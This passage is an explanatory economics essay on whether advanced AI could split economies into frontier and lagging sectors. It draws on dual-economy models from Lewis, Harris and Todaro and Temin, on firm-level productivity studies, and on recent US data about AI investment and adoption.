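# Will Advanced AI Produce a Dual Economy of Frontier and Lagging Sectors?

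## What a dual economy is and why AI raises the question

A dual economy has a small, highly productive sector and a large, much less productive one, and the movement of workers between them does not close the gap in output and pay. The Dutch economist Julius Herman Boeke introduced the idea to describe colonies, where modern plantations operated alongside traditional farming. W. Arthur Lewis built a theory of development on it in 1954, and economists such as Peter Temin have since applied it to rich countries.

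Artificial intelligence has revived the question because its effects so far are uneven. A handful of American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which house the specialised computers that run AI, while most firms use the technology lightly or not at all. The frontier sector consists of the firms and industries that turn AI into large gains in output per worker, including the companies that build it. The term is distinct from "frontier AI", the usual label for the most capable models, so a law firm that doubled its output per worker with AI would count. The lagging sector is the rest of the economy, where output per worker grows slowly.

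### Five terms

Output per worker is the value that a firm, an industry or a country adds in a year, divided by the number of people who work there. If a bakery's ten workers make bread worth $1 million more than the flour, power and other supplies used to make it, its output per worker is $100,000. Statisticians often prefer to divide by hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), divides an index of output by an index of hours, which covers owners and unpaid family workers as well as employees.

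Total factor productivity compares output with all inputs combined, including labour, buildings and machines. If the bakery's staff reorganise their shifts and bake a fifth more bread with the same ovens and the same hours, total factor productivity rises by a fifth. A second oven would also raise output per worker, but total factor productivity would not change if the oven added only what an oven normally adds. The distinction matters for AI because AI relies on so much equipment. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, US Federal Reserve researchers Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that the statistics may credit a gain to extra capital when it belongs to total factor productivity, or the reverse.

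The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital. In the third quarter of 2026, workers at American nonfarm businesses received 52.7% of what those businesses produced, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947.

The elasticity of substitution between AI and labour measures how readily firms switch between them when their relative price changes. It is the percentage change in AI used per worker divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the price of AI. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a firm uses 2% more of it per worker, the elasticity is 2, and the firm's spending on AI rises by about 1% relative to its wage bill. If the firm uses only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and its AI spending falls relative to its wage bill. Economists call AI and labour gross substitutes when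 the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a typical Latin American economy, where about half the workforce is informal, meaning that it works outside labour law, taxation and social insurance. In the model, when the elasticity exceeds one, cheaper AI weakens demand for formal workers, and those who lose their jobs move into the informal sector. When it is below one, the formal sector expands.

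Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy, has been fast for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. It reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But fast adoption is weak evidence of deep use. The same report puts the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, in single digits across nearly all business functions.

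### Three tests

Many economies have a gap between frontier and lagging sectors, but an economy is dual only if that gap lasts, workers cannot easily cross it, and the lagging side is large enough to matter.

Persistence is the hardest to judge early on. Any new technology opens a gap between its first users and everyone else, and often the gap closes. Fortune (2026) reported that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects business adoption of AI to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, then speeding up, then levelling off. A survey taken halfway up the curve would find a wide gap whether or not the slower businesses later catch up, so a single year's figures can't show that a gap is permanent. Poor countries provide an example of a lasting gap. Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, reports that in many of the poorest countries a farm worker produces on average less than half as much as a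 worker outside farming, and that the difference remains after extensive corrections for hours and skills.

The test of whether workers can cross between sectors concerns the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more worker brings. *Dualism and Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (Temple and Woessmann, 2006) starts from the point that when this differs between sectors, moving workers from one to the other can raise total output. If pay followed productivity and workers could move freely, they would move until the difference disappeared. A lasting difference therefore points to an obstacle, such as a missing qualification, the cost of housing near the better jobs, or employers who do not need more people. Gollin cautions that the average product of labour is not the marginal product, so a gap in averages does not prove that workers are in the wrong place. This caution is especially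 relevant to AI. A company that runs data centres will have very high output per worker because each employee works with so much equipment, but one more technician may add very little.

The size of each sector matters because even poor countries have pockets of modern business and even rich countries have pockets of poverty. In Gollin's account, the large difference between them is how many people are in each sector. Suppose that a tenth of workers are in the frontier sector and produce $200,000 each, while the rest produce $50,000 each. Average output per worker is $65,000. If AI then doubles output in the frontier sector, the average rises 31% to $85,000, while the other nine tenths of workers produce the same as before. There is no agreed threshold for how large the lagging sector has to be, but a country with only a twentieth of its workforce in that sector would have a regional or social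 problem rather than a dual economy.

Ordinary inequality can be severe without meeting any of these tests. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 0.1% of Americans held $24.89 trillion in wealth and the poorer half of the population held $4.25 trillion, according to Fortune. That gap could exist in an economy where every industry was equally productive and anyone could change jobs at will. Wages can also differ widely within a single sector, as they do between a surgeon and a porter in the same hospital.

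Dividing an economy into two sectors is a simplification. Gollin gives the example of food sellers in developing countries, which range from supermarkets to market stalls to people who sell oranges carried on their heads, with nearly every size in between. He finds that dualism "disappears under the microscope" but defends it as a useful abstraction because the large differences in productivity are real, even without a clear boundary between sectors. Firms' use of AI also falls along a continuum, so the dividing line between frontier and lagging firms is partly a matter of choice.

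### Three divides

People use the phrase "dual economy" for three different gaps, and evidence for one is often quoted as evidence for another.

The narrowest gap is between firms in the same industry. A frontier firm is at the top of its industry's productivity ranking, and a laggard firm is near the bottom. One insurer may settle claims with AI in minutes while another takes weeks. This gap is comparatively easy to cross, since a claims handler can apply to the other insurer without learning a new trade, and the laggard can copy the leader or go out of business.

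Workers who move between industries usually have to retrain. Soto and colleagues sort American industries by exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work it could affect. Exposure is high in information, finance, and professional and business services; moderate in manufacturing, retail, education and health; and low in construction, utilities, transport and hospitality. The Policy Center for the New South's *AI Exacerbates the Impacts of K-Shaped Developments in the World* (2026) describes this pattern with the now popular image of the letter K, with high technology on the rising arm and traditional industries on the other.

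Borders keep most workers from moving between countries. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion in Chinese ones, although the Chinese figure leaves out large state funds. Use of generative AI rises only loosely with national income. The United States ranks 24th, with 28.3% of its population using it, compared with 61% in Singapore. A dual economy is a divide within one country, but divides within and between countries are connected. Gollin cites estimates that output per worker outside farming is about four times as high in rich countries (those at the 90th percentile of income) as in poor ones (at the 10th), while in farming it is about 45 times as high. Much of the gap between rich and poor countries is therefore a gap between their lagging sectors.

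### The US economy in late 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, is a broad review of AI in the United States, where most of the investment is going. They published it on 12 November 2026 but finished most of the analysis in June, so newer figures already exist for some of its numbers.

The most obvious effect is a boom in construction and equipment. Plans for new data centres rose from almost $300 billion in 2024 to more than $1 trillion in 2025, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's summary of a Federal Reserve paper, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment for them had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, by November 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh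 (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that spending will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make the boom larger relative to the economy than the American canal, railway, electrification and motorway booms were in their day.

The totals greatly overstate how much this spending adds to the rest of the economy. Imported equipment counts as investment in the national accounts but is then subtracted as imports. The Federal Reserve economists estimate that about half the spending goes abroad; Furman assumes three quarters and suspects the true share is higher. Using the Fed's large model of the economy, he finds that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. He presents this as one model's result, and it excludes any productivity gains. Private investment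 in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction has fallen by 22% in a year. Higher interest rates, which the buildout's extra demand helps to cause, may explain part of these declines, but factories and offices may also have unrelated problems.

The firms that sell AI are growing very fast. Carollo and colleagues find that AI model producers already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, and that a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, dominate model development in the United States. Spending on the machines is also concentrated. Five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects the 2026 figure to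 exceed $800 billion, more than the cash their operations bring in.

Among the firms that buy AI, use is widespread but shallow. About 20% of American firms use AI according to the Census Bureau's survey, and 58% to 78% according to other surveys. The estimates differ because the surveys word their questions differently, sample different firms and weight them differently. More than 40% of workers use AI at work, but only about 10% do so every day, according to 金融界's report on the Fed paper. Firms tend to limit AI to a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and use it relatively little in research and development, where it might contribute most to long-run growth.

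AI's effects on jobs are small and disputed. One study that Carollo and colleagues cite found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers of the same age fell by nearly 20% from 2024. By contrast, the baseline model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a study of the US national accounts, associates AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, though the results weaken under different assumptions about timing. A reviewer for Brookings concluded that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

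Productivity is the measure that matters most for a dual economy, and experiments show gains from AI that are not yet clear in national statistics. Studies of single tasks find gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, according to Stanford HAI. Yet Carollo and colleagues judge the effect on the whole economy to be small so far, and trace most of the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. Newer figures give little reason to revise that judgment. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which first estimated growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%. On 8 December the bureau raised the figure to 2.4%, barely above the average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. Growth in the third quarter alone was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but quarterly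 rates are volatile, and the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%.

Soto and colleagues offer a reason for the mismatch. A programmer who writes code faster does not make the firm more productive if the work then waits for someone to review it. They also looked for a gap between industries. Output per worker has grown faster in highly exposed industries, but the trends in the three groups of industries have kept roughly the same relation over time. They argue that a widening gap would be an early sign of an AI effect, though these industries may have been on different paths anyway. AI's effect is also hard to measure because the national accounts have no separate line for AI and much of its contribution may appear in the industries that buy it.

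### Two expectations

AI may split the economy permanently, or the present unevenness may be the ordinary early stage of a technology that will eventually reach everyone. Forecasts differ because they depend on how fast AI improves and spreads, how well it can substitute for human labour, and how well firms and workers adapt, all of which are hard to predict (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Those who expect a lasting split think firms that already have the data, money and skilled staff will use AI to pull further ahead without hiring many people. Workers who might have moved into well-paid office jobs will stay in care, catering or transport, where output per worker rises slowly. In their view, AI will stop spreading before it reaches the whole economy. Fortune reports that Oxford Economics expects businesses never to integrate AI fully because it cannot replace physical trades. The Penn Wharton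 Budget Model, a forecasting group, expects adoption to level off in the early 2030s. Both forecasts would change if robots became cheap and capable, so the expectation of a lasting split rests partly on a guess about machines that do not yet exist at scale.

Those who expect AI to spread eventually think it will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, which reached most of the economy and kept raising productivity for many years, usually long after the first heavy investment. Carollo and colleagues think large, lasting gains are likely, and note that ChatGPT had launched only three and a half years earlier. Spending may also spread some of the benefit. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, argued in January 2026 that people whose jobs AI has enhanced earn more and spend more in local restaurants, which raises demand for low-skilled work (Fortune, 2026).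 This would bring jobs and perhaps better pay to the lagging sector, but it would not make waiters more productive, so the gap in output per worker could remain even as its effect on living standards shrank.

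## Lewis's two-sector model, and what happens when the leading sector stops hiring

Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, explained how a poor country becomes rich. A small modern sector hires workers from a large poor sector until no cheap labour is left. A dual economy is therefore temporary unless the hiring stops before then. The model is useful for thinking about AI because AI may let leading firms grow without hiring more people.

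### How hiring closes the gap

Lewis sorted people by whether they work with capital. In the capitalist sector, workers use machinery, and the machinery's owners take a profit. Everyone else is in the subsistence sector. Most of them are small farmers, but Lewis also counted dock workers who wait for an occasional shift, market traders who make a few sales a day, and domestic servants, who in Barbados made up 16% of the population. He thought these trades held far more people than they needed. If half the porters at a station left, the other half could still carry all the bags. Economists call workers who could leave with little or no loss of output surplus labour.

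A farmer's son will not take a factory job that pays less than his share of the family's harvest, so that share sets a floor under factory pay. Lewis estimated that factories usually paid 30% or more above that floor, partly to cover the cost of living in town and partly to persuade people to accept a more regimented life. As long as more people want factory work at that wage than there are jobs, employers can expand without raising pay.

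Owners in the capitalist sector hire until the marginal product of labour has fallen to the wage. Everyone hired before that point adds more than the wage, and the owners keep the difference. Growth depends on their spending it on machinery, because each worker then adds more and the owners can profitably hire more people at the same wage. Profits rise and pay for more machinery. Lewis thought this explained how countries that had saved 4% or 5% of their income came to save 12% to 15%. People who live on profits do most of the saving, and their share of income grows.

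In a made-up economy of 100 workers, each worker in the lagging sector produces 20 and earns 20. Frontier employers pay 26, or 30% more. The Lth worker they hire adds 60 − L to output, so the tenth adds 50 and the 34th adds 26. Employers stop there, because the 35th would add less than the wage. The 34 frontier workers produce 1,462 (the area under the line 60 − L from 0 to 34), the other 66 workers produce 1,320, and total output is 2,782. Wages total 2,204, or 79% of output, and the owners keep the remaining 578.

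Now suppose the owners invest in machinery that raises the marginal product of the Lth worker to 80 − L. Employers hire 54 people, still at a wage of 26, and total output rises by 36% to 3,782. Twenty people move to better-paid jobs, and nobody else's pay changes. Total pay rises by only about 5% while profits more than double, so the labour share drops to 61%. Lewis expected this drop, since workers in his model gain from growth only because more of them get the better-paid jobs.

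The process ends at the turning point, when surplus labour runs out and wages begin to rise everywhere. In the invented economy, this happens when the marginal product reaches 126 − L. Employers then want all 100 workers at a wage of 26 and must offer more to expand further. Lewis thought wages could start rising sooner. As people leave the land, those who stay share the harvest among fewer people, so factories have to offer more to attract them. Wages may also rise early if growing towns push up the price of food or farmers adopt better methods. He added that even after a country passes its turning point, its employers could hold wages down by bringing in workers from countries with surplus labour or by investing there instead.

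The example departs from Lewis in one respect. Each person who leaves the lagging sector reduces its output by 20, whereas Lewis often assumed that the loss was close to zero. He did not think this assumption was essential, provided that employers could keep hiring at a constant wage.

### Why people wait for jobs that do not exist

In Lewis's model, workers move when there is a job for them. In much of tropical Africa in the 1960s, people kept moving to cities where many of them could not find work. This also happened outside Africa. *Life Earnings and Rural-Urban Migration* puts measured unemployment at 25% in Mexico City and 17% in Manila, and examines why people kept coming.

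Harris and Todaro (1970), in *Migration, Unemployment and Development*, answered that a migrant weighs the city wage by the chance of earning it. People move until

rural wage = urban wage × (urban jobs ÷ people in the urban workforce).

With a rural wage of 20, an urban wage of 26 and 34 urban jobs, the expected urban wage equals the rural wage when about 44 people are in the city. Ten of them are out of work. Nobody gains by leaving or joining them, because a 77% chance of earning 26 is worth the same as a certain 20. Total output is about 200 lower than if the ten had stayed on the land, because they produce nothing in the city.

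Ordinarily the unemployed would offer to work for less and employers would hire them. Harris and Todaro assumed that politics fixes the urban wage well above farm earnings, so this cannot happen and the unemployment lasts. They also treated hiring as a lottery in which every job seeker has the same chance. In practice qualifications and contacts matter a great deal, but Harris and Todaro argued that their main conclusions do not depend on exactly how employers choose.

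Creating urban jobs can therefore increase unemployment. If the number of urban jobs rises from 34 to 54, the 20 new jobs draw in 26 people, so the urban workforce grows from 44 to 70 and unemployment rises from ten to 16. For this reason, Harris and Todaro warned that wage subsidies and government hiring could make matters worse. They proposed combining partial subsidies with limits on migration, though such limits hurt the people they keep out.

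The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the frontier sector cuts its workforce to 19, the number of people competing for those jobs eventually falls to about 25, leaving only six unemployed. Unemployment falls because people have given up on frontier jobs. In a rich country, the equivalent would be graduates who spend a year applying for analyst jobs and then settle for work in a café. The unemployment rate would fall as they did so, which makes it a poor measure of whether a divide is closing.

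Harris and Todaro assumed that every farm worker adds something to output, rather than relying on surplus labour, which they thought rare in Africa and doubtful elsewhere. Their condition needs only a lasting pay gap and jobs that are hard to get, so it applies more easily to rich countries than Lewis's model does.

### Temin's two Americas

Temin (2015), in *The American Dual Economy*, applied Lewis's model to the United States. He placed about 30% of the population, roughly those with a college degree, in an FTE sector, named for finance, technology and electronics. The other 70% are in a low-wage sector. They serve food, clean hospitals, drive vehicles and move goods around shops and factories, in jobs he judged too varied for robots to do. They sell services to the FTE sector much as Lewis's farmers sold food to the towns. The boundary lies somewhere between the median worker's pay of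 about $40,000 a year and the $100,000 or more that the top tenth of earners made. Temin reports that middle-wage jobs, which lie between the two sectors, fell by 6% between 1993 and 2010, while better-paid and worse-paid jobs both increased.

Lewis thought shortages of capital held back the modern sector. Temin widened capital to include education and what he calls social capital, meaning trust and the personal contacts through which people hear about jobs. Lewis had treated a lack of skills as a temporary problem, because employers or governments would soon train the people they needed. Temin sees it as the main barrier between the sectors. A child has to start early and stay in education for sixteen years or more, and even then a good job is uncertain, so Temin compares the decision to pursue an education with the gamble facing Harris and Todaro's migrants. About a third of college students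 from the poorest quarter of households graduate, compared with two thirds from the richest quarter. Tuition and fees at the leading state universities rose by 250% after inflation between 1980 and 2012. Temin blames political choices for much of this.

He told MIT News in *America's two-track economy* (2017) that the Lewis model "actually works" for the United States, because the economy can grow while growth "detaches" from the lower sector. In this version of the model, almost no workers move from the lower sector to the upper one.

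Temin, however, divided the sectors by education and pay, neither of which measures output per worker. His low-wage sector includes, for example, an Arizona history teacher who had three degrees, was the state's Teacher of the Year for 2015, and expected to retire on less than $50,000. That classification may reflect school budgets more than the teacher's output. His evidence for a lasting divide in pay is therefore stronger than his evidence for a lasting divide in productivity.

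Temin's remedy, better schools and cheaper universities, also depends on the upper sector continuing to hire graduates. He wrote when computers were mainly replacing routine factory and clerical work, and professionals were gaining from them. If AI reduces the hiring of graduates, more graduates would compete for the same jobs, as rural migrants do in Harris and Todaro's model.

### When machines fill the jobs

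Lewis considered Karl Marx's argument that machines would keep adding to a "reserve army" of the unemployed. He rejected it on the evidence that investment had reduced unemployment in the past. He also treated a labour-saving invention as equivalent to an increase in labour's marginal product, so in his model better machines always make it worthwhile to hire more people.

Schlogl and Sumner (2020), in *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation*, drop this assumption. They divide the economy into an automation-prone sector, where machines can do the work easily, and an automation-resistant sector, where they cannot. A robot or a program acts like an extra worker who needs no wage, and owners can install as many as are profitable. This puts downward pressure on wages in the automation-prone sector. Once a machine costs less than the lowest pay people will accept,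 employers switch to machines and workers move to the resistant sector. The growing sector therefore loses workers instead of drawing them in, as it does in Lewis's model. In both models, profits make up a growing share of income.

The most important difference is the turning point. Lewis's surplus eventually runs out because a country has only so many farmers, but the number of machines has no such limit. Schlogl and Sumner conclude that their model arguably has no turning point. Workers' pay then depends on demand for the work that machines cannot do, and on how quickly the range of such work shrinks.

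That demand can be large. In 1841, 22% of people in the British census worked in agriculture, and today fewer than 1% do, yet industries that hardly existed in 1841 absorbed their descendants. Schlogl and Sumner describe workers in some developing countries who moved from low-productivity farming to low-productivity services, and countries where the Lewis process reversed as industry shrank early, which economists call premature deindustrialisation. A modern sector can therefore stop absorbing people before a country becomes rich, although automation is only one possible cause.

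Some work that machines cannot do pays well. Surgeons and electricians, for example, would both be in the resistant sector. The reversal produces a dual economy only if displaced workers end up in jobs where output per worker is low, which is an assumption of the invented economy.

Suppose AI does part of the work that used to make extra staff worth hiring. A law firm may once have gained a lot from a tenth junior lawyer to review documents that software now reviews. The marginal product of the Lth frontier worker falls from 60 − L to 45 − L, and the machines produce 1,000 on their own. Employers keep 19 people at a wage of 26, and the other 15 move to the lagging sector.

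| | Before | Lewis-style growth | AI replaces frontier workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal product of the Lth frontier worker | 60 − L | 80 − L | 45 − L |
| Frontier jobs | 34 | 54 | 19 |
| Lagging jobs | 66 | 46 | 81 |
| Total output | 2,782 | 3,782 | 3,294.5 |
| Total pay | 2,204 | 2,324 | 2,114 |
| Profits | 578 | 1,458 | 1,180.5 |
| Labour share | 79% | 61% | 64% |
| Output per frontier worker | 43 | 53 | 88 |

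Total output rises by about 18% while total pay falls by about 4%. The fall in total pay is small because only 15 people lose anything, but each of them takes a 23% pay cut. A frontier worker used to produce about twice as much as a lagging worker and now produces more than four times as much.

The labour share is a poor guide to which kind of growth is under way. It falls from 79% to 64% when AI replaces workers, and further, to 61%, in Lewis's version, where workers gain. The number of frontier jobs clearly distinguishes the two cases.

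The example also shows how automation can raise profits while shrinking the economy. When a frontier employer lays off a worker, it saves a wage of 26, but the worker then produces only 20 in the lagging sector. Employers gain if the machines produce more than 397.5 after running costs, but total output falls unless they produce more than 487.5. The machines in the example produce 1,000, well above both thresholds, but if half of that went on chips and electricity, the economy would grow by less than 1%.

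### What drives the result

The fall in total pay depends on fixed prices, and prices would probably change as the frontier sector's products became more plentiful. If lagging workers could charge just 5.6% more for their services, with frontier pay and hiring unchanged, total pay measured in frontier goods would return to its original level. But 15 more people are now selling those services, which tends to push their price down. Whether the price rises or falls overall depends on what people buy as they get richer.

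The example may understate the losses because it assumes constant returns in the lagging sector, so that the 81st worker produces as much as the first. Demand for services such as dog walking is limited, so extra workers may add less. Under Lewis's assumption of surplus labour, the 15 newcomers would add nothing, and 81 people would share the 1,320 that 66 produced before. Each would get about 16 instead of 20. Even if frontier pay stayed at 26, total pay would fall by 18%, and everyone in the lagging sector would bear part of the loss.

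The example also leaves out new tasks. Past technologies created jobs that nobody had predicted, and AI may do the same in the frontier sector. If new work raised the marginal product back to 60 − L while the machines went on producing 1,000, employers would rehire all 15 people. Total output would reach 3,782, as in Lewis-style growth, and total pay would return to 2,204. The number of frontier jobs depends most on how many new tasks AI creates, and there is little evidence on that yet.

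Profits more than double in the AI case, and in Lewis's model they would pay for the next round of hiring, but only if the owners buy equipment that people work with. If they buy more machines of the kind that replaced the 15, the marginal product of labour falls again. If they spent the profits on restaurants and home repairs, they would raise demand for workers in the lagging sector. If all the extra profit went to foreign AI companies, national income would be 2,692, about 3% lower than before AI arrived, even though output rose 18%.

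This also assumes that frontier pay stays at 26 even though 15 people want their old jobs back. If pay fell to 20, employers would keep 25 people instead of 19. But total pay would fall to 2,000, so workers as a group would be no better off.

### Does a rich country have a sector to fall back on?

Lewis excluded the United Kingdom and north-west Europe from his model, writing that unlimited labour was "obviously not true" of them. Rich countries have no mass of farmers who could leave the land without reducing farm output, and few people there live near subsistence.

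Temin replies that Lewis never meant bare survival. Lewis's subsistence workers usually earned more than they needed to stay alive, and his wage floor could be simply a conventional standard of living. Defenders can add that Lewis's argument needs only a large group of people whom frontier employers can hire without raising the wage, and that he saw lasting pay gaps between competing workers in the most advanced economies.

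The reply holds for wages but not for what happens to people who lose their jobs. A family farm takes in a returning son and shares its food with him, however little he adds to the harvest. But a café in Ohio hires a former paralegal only if it has enough customers to need another waiter, and it must pay at least the minimum wage. Some displaced workers in a rich country would therefore become unemployed or leave the workforce instead of crowding into the lagging sector, as the model predicts they would.

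Gollin also questions Lewis's assumption that the subsistence sector cannot make productive use of capital. Without that assumption, Gollin argues, owners would surely invest some of their money there, where a little equipment could make a large difference, and the two sectors would not stay separate. The assumption looks even weaker for AI, because a plumber can subscribe to the same software as a bank. By Lewis's own reasoning, this could matter a great deal, because employers in the other sector have to pay more to attract workers when subsistence workers become more productive. But the gain may be small until machines can do physical work, since software can speed up a plumber's quotes and invoices but can't shorten the drive to the next house.

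*Against the Lewis Model* (Phenomenal World, 2026) is a broader attack. It argues that Lewis had the history backwards, because many poor countries started out short of workers, and governments and landowners created surplus labour by force. According to work by Giovanni Arrighi that the essay cites, labour in Zimbabwe was scarce from 1903 to 1920, and Lewis's model fitted only briefly in the 1920s, after a long campaign to take land from the indigenous population. Lewis described imperial powers seizing land and imposing taxes to drive people into wage work, but he gave these methods no role in how his model works.

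The essay's second argument bears more directly on AI. Following Marx, its author holds that growth keeps recreating surplus labour, because employers replace workers with machines whenever wages rise, and cites research that finds this pattern. On this view, Lewis mistook an exceptional period for the normal course of development. Average pay for American production workers almost doubled between 1948 and 1979 but rose only 11% over the next four decades, even though the United States was supposed to have passed its turning point long before.

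If this is right, AI would speed up an old process, and a turning point could keep receding because firms would gain more from automating as workers came closer to being scarce. But flat wages are weak evidence of surplus labour, since weaker unions and competition from imports, both of which Temin emphasises, could hold down pay even if every worker were fully employed and hard to replace. The essay tends to treat weak bargaining power as surplus labour, but Lewis's surplus consists of people whose departure would barely reduce output. Lewis's theory also accounts for the American figures better than the essay allows. He predicted that employers in a country past its turning point would look for workers abroad, and that this would hold down wages at home. The essay concedes that later economists mostly ignored this part of his theory.

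Sender and Cramer, in *What development economists miss in the Lewis Model*, think the model is less wrong than many of its rivals but want to amend it. They argue that economists have too often equated the low-productivity sector with farming and the high-productivity sector with urban factories, and that this is increasingly misleading. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to put every technology company in the frontier sector and every hospital or builder in the lagging one. A software firm can spend heavily on AI and produce no more per employee than before, while a builder who uses it to plan jobs and order materials might become much more productive than other local builders.

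## Why leading firms pull away from the rest, and what AI adds

The gap between leading firms and the rest is much older than generative AI. In many industries the best firms produce several times as much per worker as the weakest, and between 2001 and 2013 the leaders in rich countries moved further ahead. AI could widen the gap if leading firms use it more and gain more from it, or narrow it by giving weaker firms know-how they lack.

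### The gap before generative AI

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019), in *The Best versus the Rest*, measured the gap between leading firms and the rest with company accounts from 24 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They left out farming and finance, as well as firms that averaged 20 or fewer employees, which the database covers poorly. In each industry and year, they ranked firms from all the countries together and called the most productive 5% the global frontier, about 80 companies in a typical industry.

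Frontier firms, the most productive 5%, were three to four times as productive as the other 95%, and their lead was growing. Between 2001 and 2013, their output per worker rose by about 40% in manufacturing and 54% in services, compared with 7% and 5% at other firms. The annual increases were 2.8 and 3.6 log points for frontier firms and 0.6 and 0.4 for the others (for small changes, a log point is roughly 1%).

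Leaders can look more productive without being more efficient. A firm that raises its prices appears to produce more, because company accounts record revenue, and a firm that buys more machinery produces more per worker. Andrews and colleagues tested whether these effects explain the widening gap between leading firms and the rest. The gap in total factor productivity, which adjusts for machinery, widened about as much as the gap in output per worker. Leading service firms gained power to charge more, but this accounted for less than a third of the widening. Andrews and colleagues attribute most of what remains to technology in a broad sense that includes management and know-how. The remainder also includes staff training, brand-building and reorganisation, which balance sheets mostly miss.

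Firms enter and leave the top 5% every year, but entry became harder. In 2001–2003, about 31% of frontier firms in services had been outside the top fifth of their industry a year earlier. By 2011–2013 that share had fallen to 23%.

The employment figures matter most for a dual economy. Frontier firms took a growing share of sales and paid higher wages, yet their workforces grew at about the same pace as those of other firms. Years before generative AI, these firms were pulling ahead without the extra hiring that closes the gap in Lewis's model.

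The weakest firms are harder to study because many are tiny. In *Last but Not Least*, Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024) used official records covering nearly all firms in 13 countries from 1995 to 2014. Eleven of the countries are European, and the United States is not included. The researchers defined laggards as the least productive 40% of firms in each industry and country. These firms employ almost 30% of workers but produce less than 12% of value added. In the bottom tenth, firms average six employees, and output per worker is about a fifth of that at a firm in the middle of the ranking.

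Laggards also grow fastest. For each extra 10% gap in productivity between a firm and the top tenth of firms in its country and industry, the firm's productivity grew about two percentage points faster a year. Part of this is probably recovery from temporary bad luck, as when a firm loses a big contract, drops into the bottom group one year and recovers the next. The figures also leave out laggards that closed. Even so, catch-up was slower in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, where a 10% gap was associated with 1.6 points of extra growth, compared with 2.2 in other industries. The difference was larger for total factor productivity, at 0.9 points against 1.7.

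Lagging firms can grow fast while the gap between them and the leaders widens, because the leaders keep improving while others copy them. Suppose the leaders' own efforts raise their productivity by 4% a year, and other firms close a fifth of the gap each year. The gap settles at about 20%, because a fifth of 20% is 4%, which offsets the leaders' growth. If other firms close only a tenth each year, it settles at about 40%. The gap can therefore last indefinitely even if every lagging firm learns from the leaders.

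Andrews and colleagues estimate that the catch-up rate fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–2014, with most of the fall coming before the financial crisis. By the same arithmetic, that would eventually widen the gap by about 40%, even if the leaders advanced no faster. AI could affect how fast the leaders advance, how fast other firms copy them, or both.

### Why copying the leaders became harder

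Computers pay off when a firm also buys suitable software, trains its staff, hires specialists and reorganises the work around them, so buying the same machines as a rival is not enough. These complementary investments take time and money, and a small firm has few sales over which to spread the cost. Berlingieri and colleagues found that laggards in digital industries caught up especially slowly in countries where workers' education matched their jobs poorly and where small firms paid much higher interest than large ones. This suggests that skills and finance are obstacles, although the 13 countries studied also differ in many other ways.

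Scale gives leaders a further advantage. Once a company has written a program, another copy costs almost nothing, so the best product can serve a whole market. Some products, such as online marketplaces, become more useful as more people join. In information services, the gap in output per worker between the top 2% of firms and the rest of the top 5% widened by 3.4% a year. Customers also bring data, which a company can use to improve its product and attract more customers. A small firm can rent the computing power to analyse an enormous dataset, but it has too few customers to supply one.

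New ideas also seem to spread less widely. Andrews and colleagues cite research that technologies now reach new countries sooner but spread to a smaller share of the firms in each. Weak competition may be one reason. In their data, young firms became scarcer and older firms that kept losing money became more likely to survive, which reduces the pressure to copy better rivals. In service industries such as law, retail and transport, the gap between leading firms and the rest grew most where governments had done least to open markets. They estimate that slow reform explains about 40% of the widening in these industries, but acknowledge that the causes are hard to separate.

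Small firms can rent AI by subscription, which should help them keep up. Cloud computing, which lets firms rent computers over the internet, should have helped in a similar way, but laggards caught up slightly more slowly in industries that bought more IT services. After Berlingieri and colleagues accounted for other digital investment, this disadvantage seemed to disappear and perhaps reverse. They interpret this to mean that firms need some equipment and skills of their own before rented technology helps them.

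### Who uses AI

In 2025, 52.0% of large firms in the OECD countries with data used AI, compared with 17.4% of small ones, according to the OECD. The share of all firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025.

AI use is now growing fastest in industries that started late. The share of firms using AI rose by 62.5% in a year in hotels and restaurants and by 59.1% in construction. In information and communications, 57.3% of firms already used it, and 87.9% of those in Sweden did, which leaves less room to grow. An S-curve of adoption would produce this pattern. But a high growth rate from a low base does not mean that an industry is catching up. An industry where use rises from 8% to 13% has grown by 62.5% but gained only five points, while one that goes from 45% to 57% has gained twelve.

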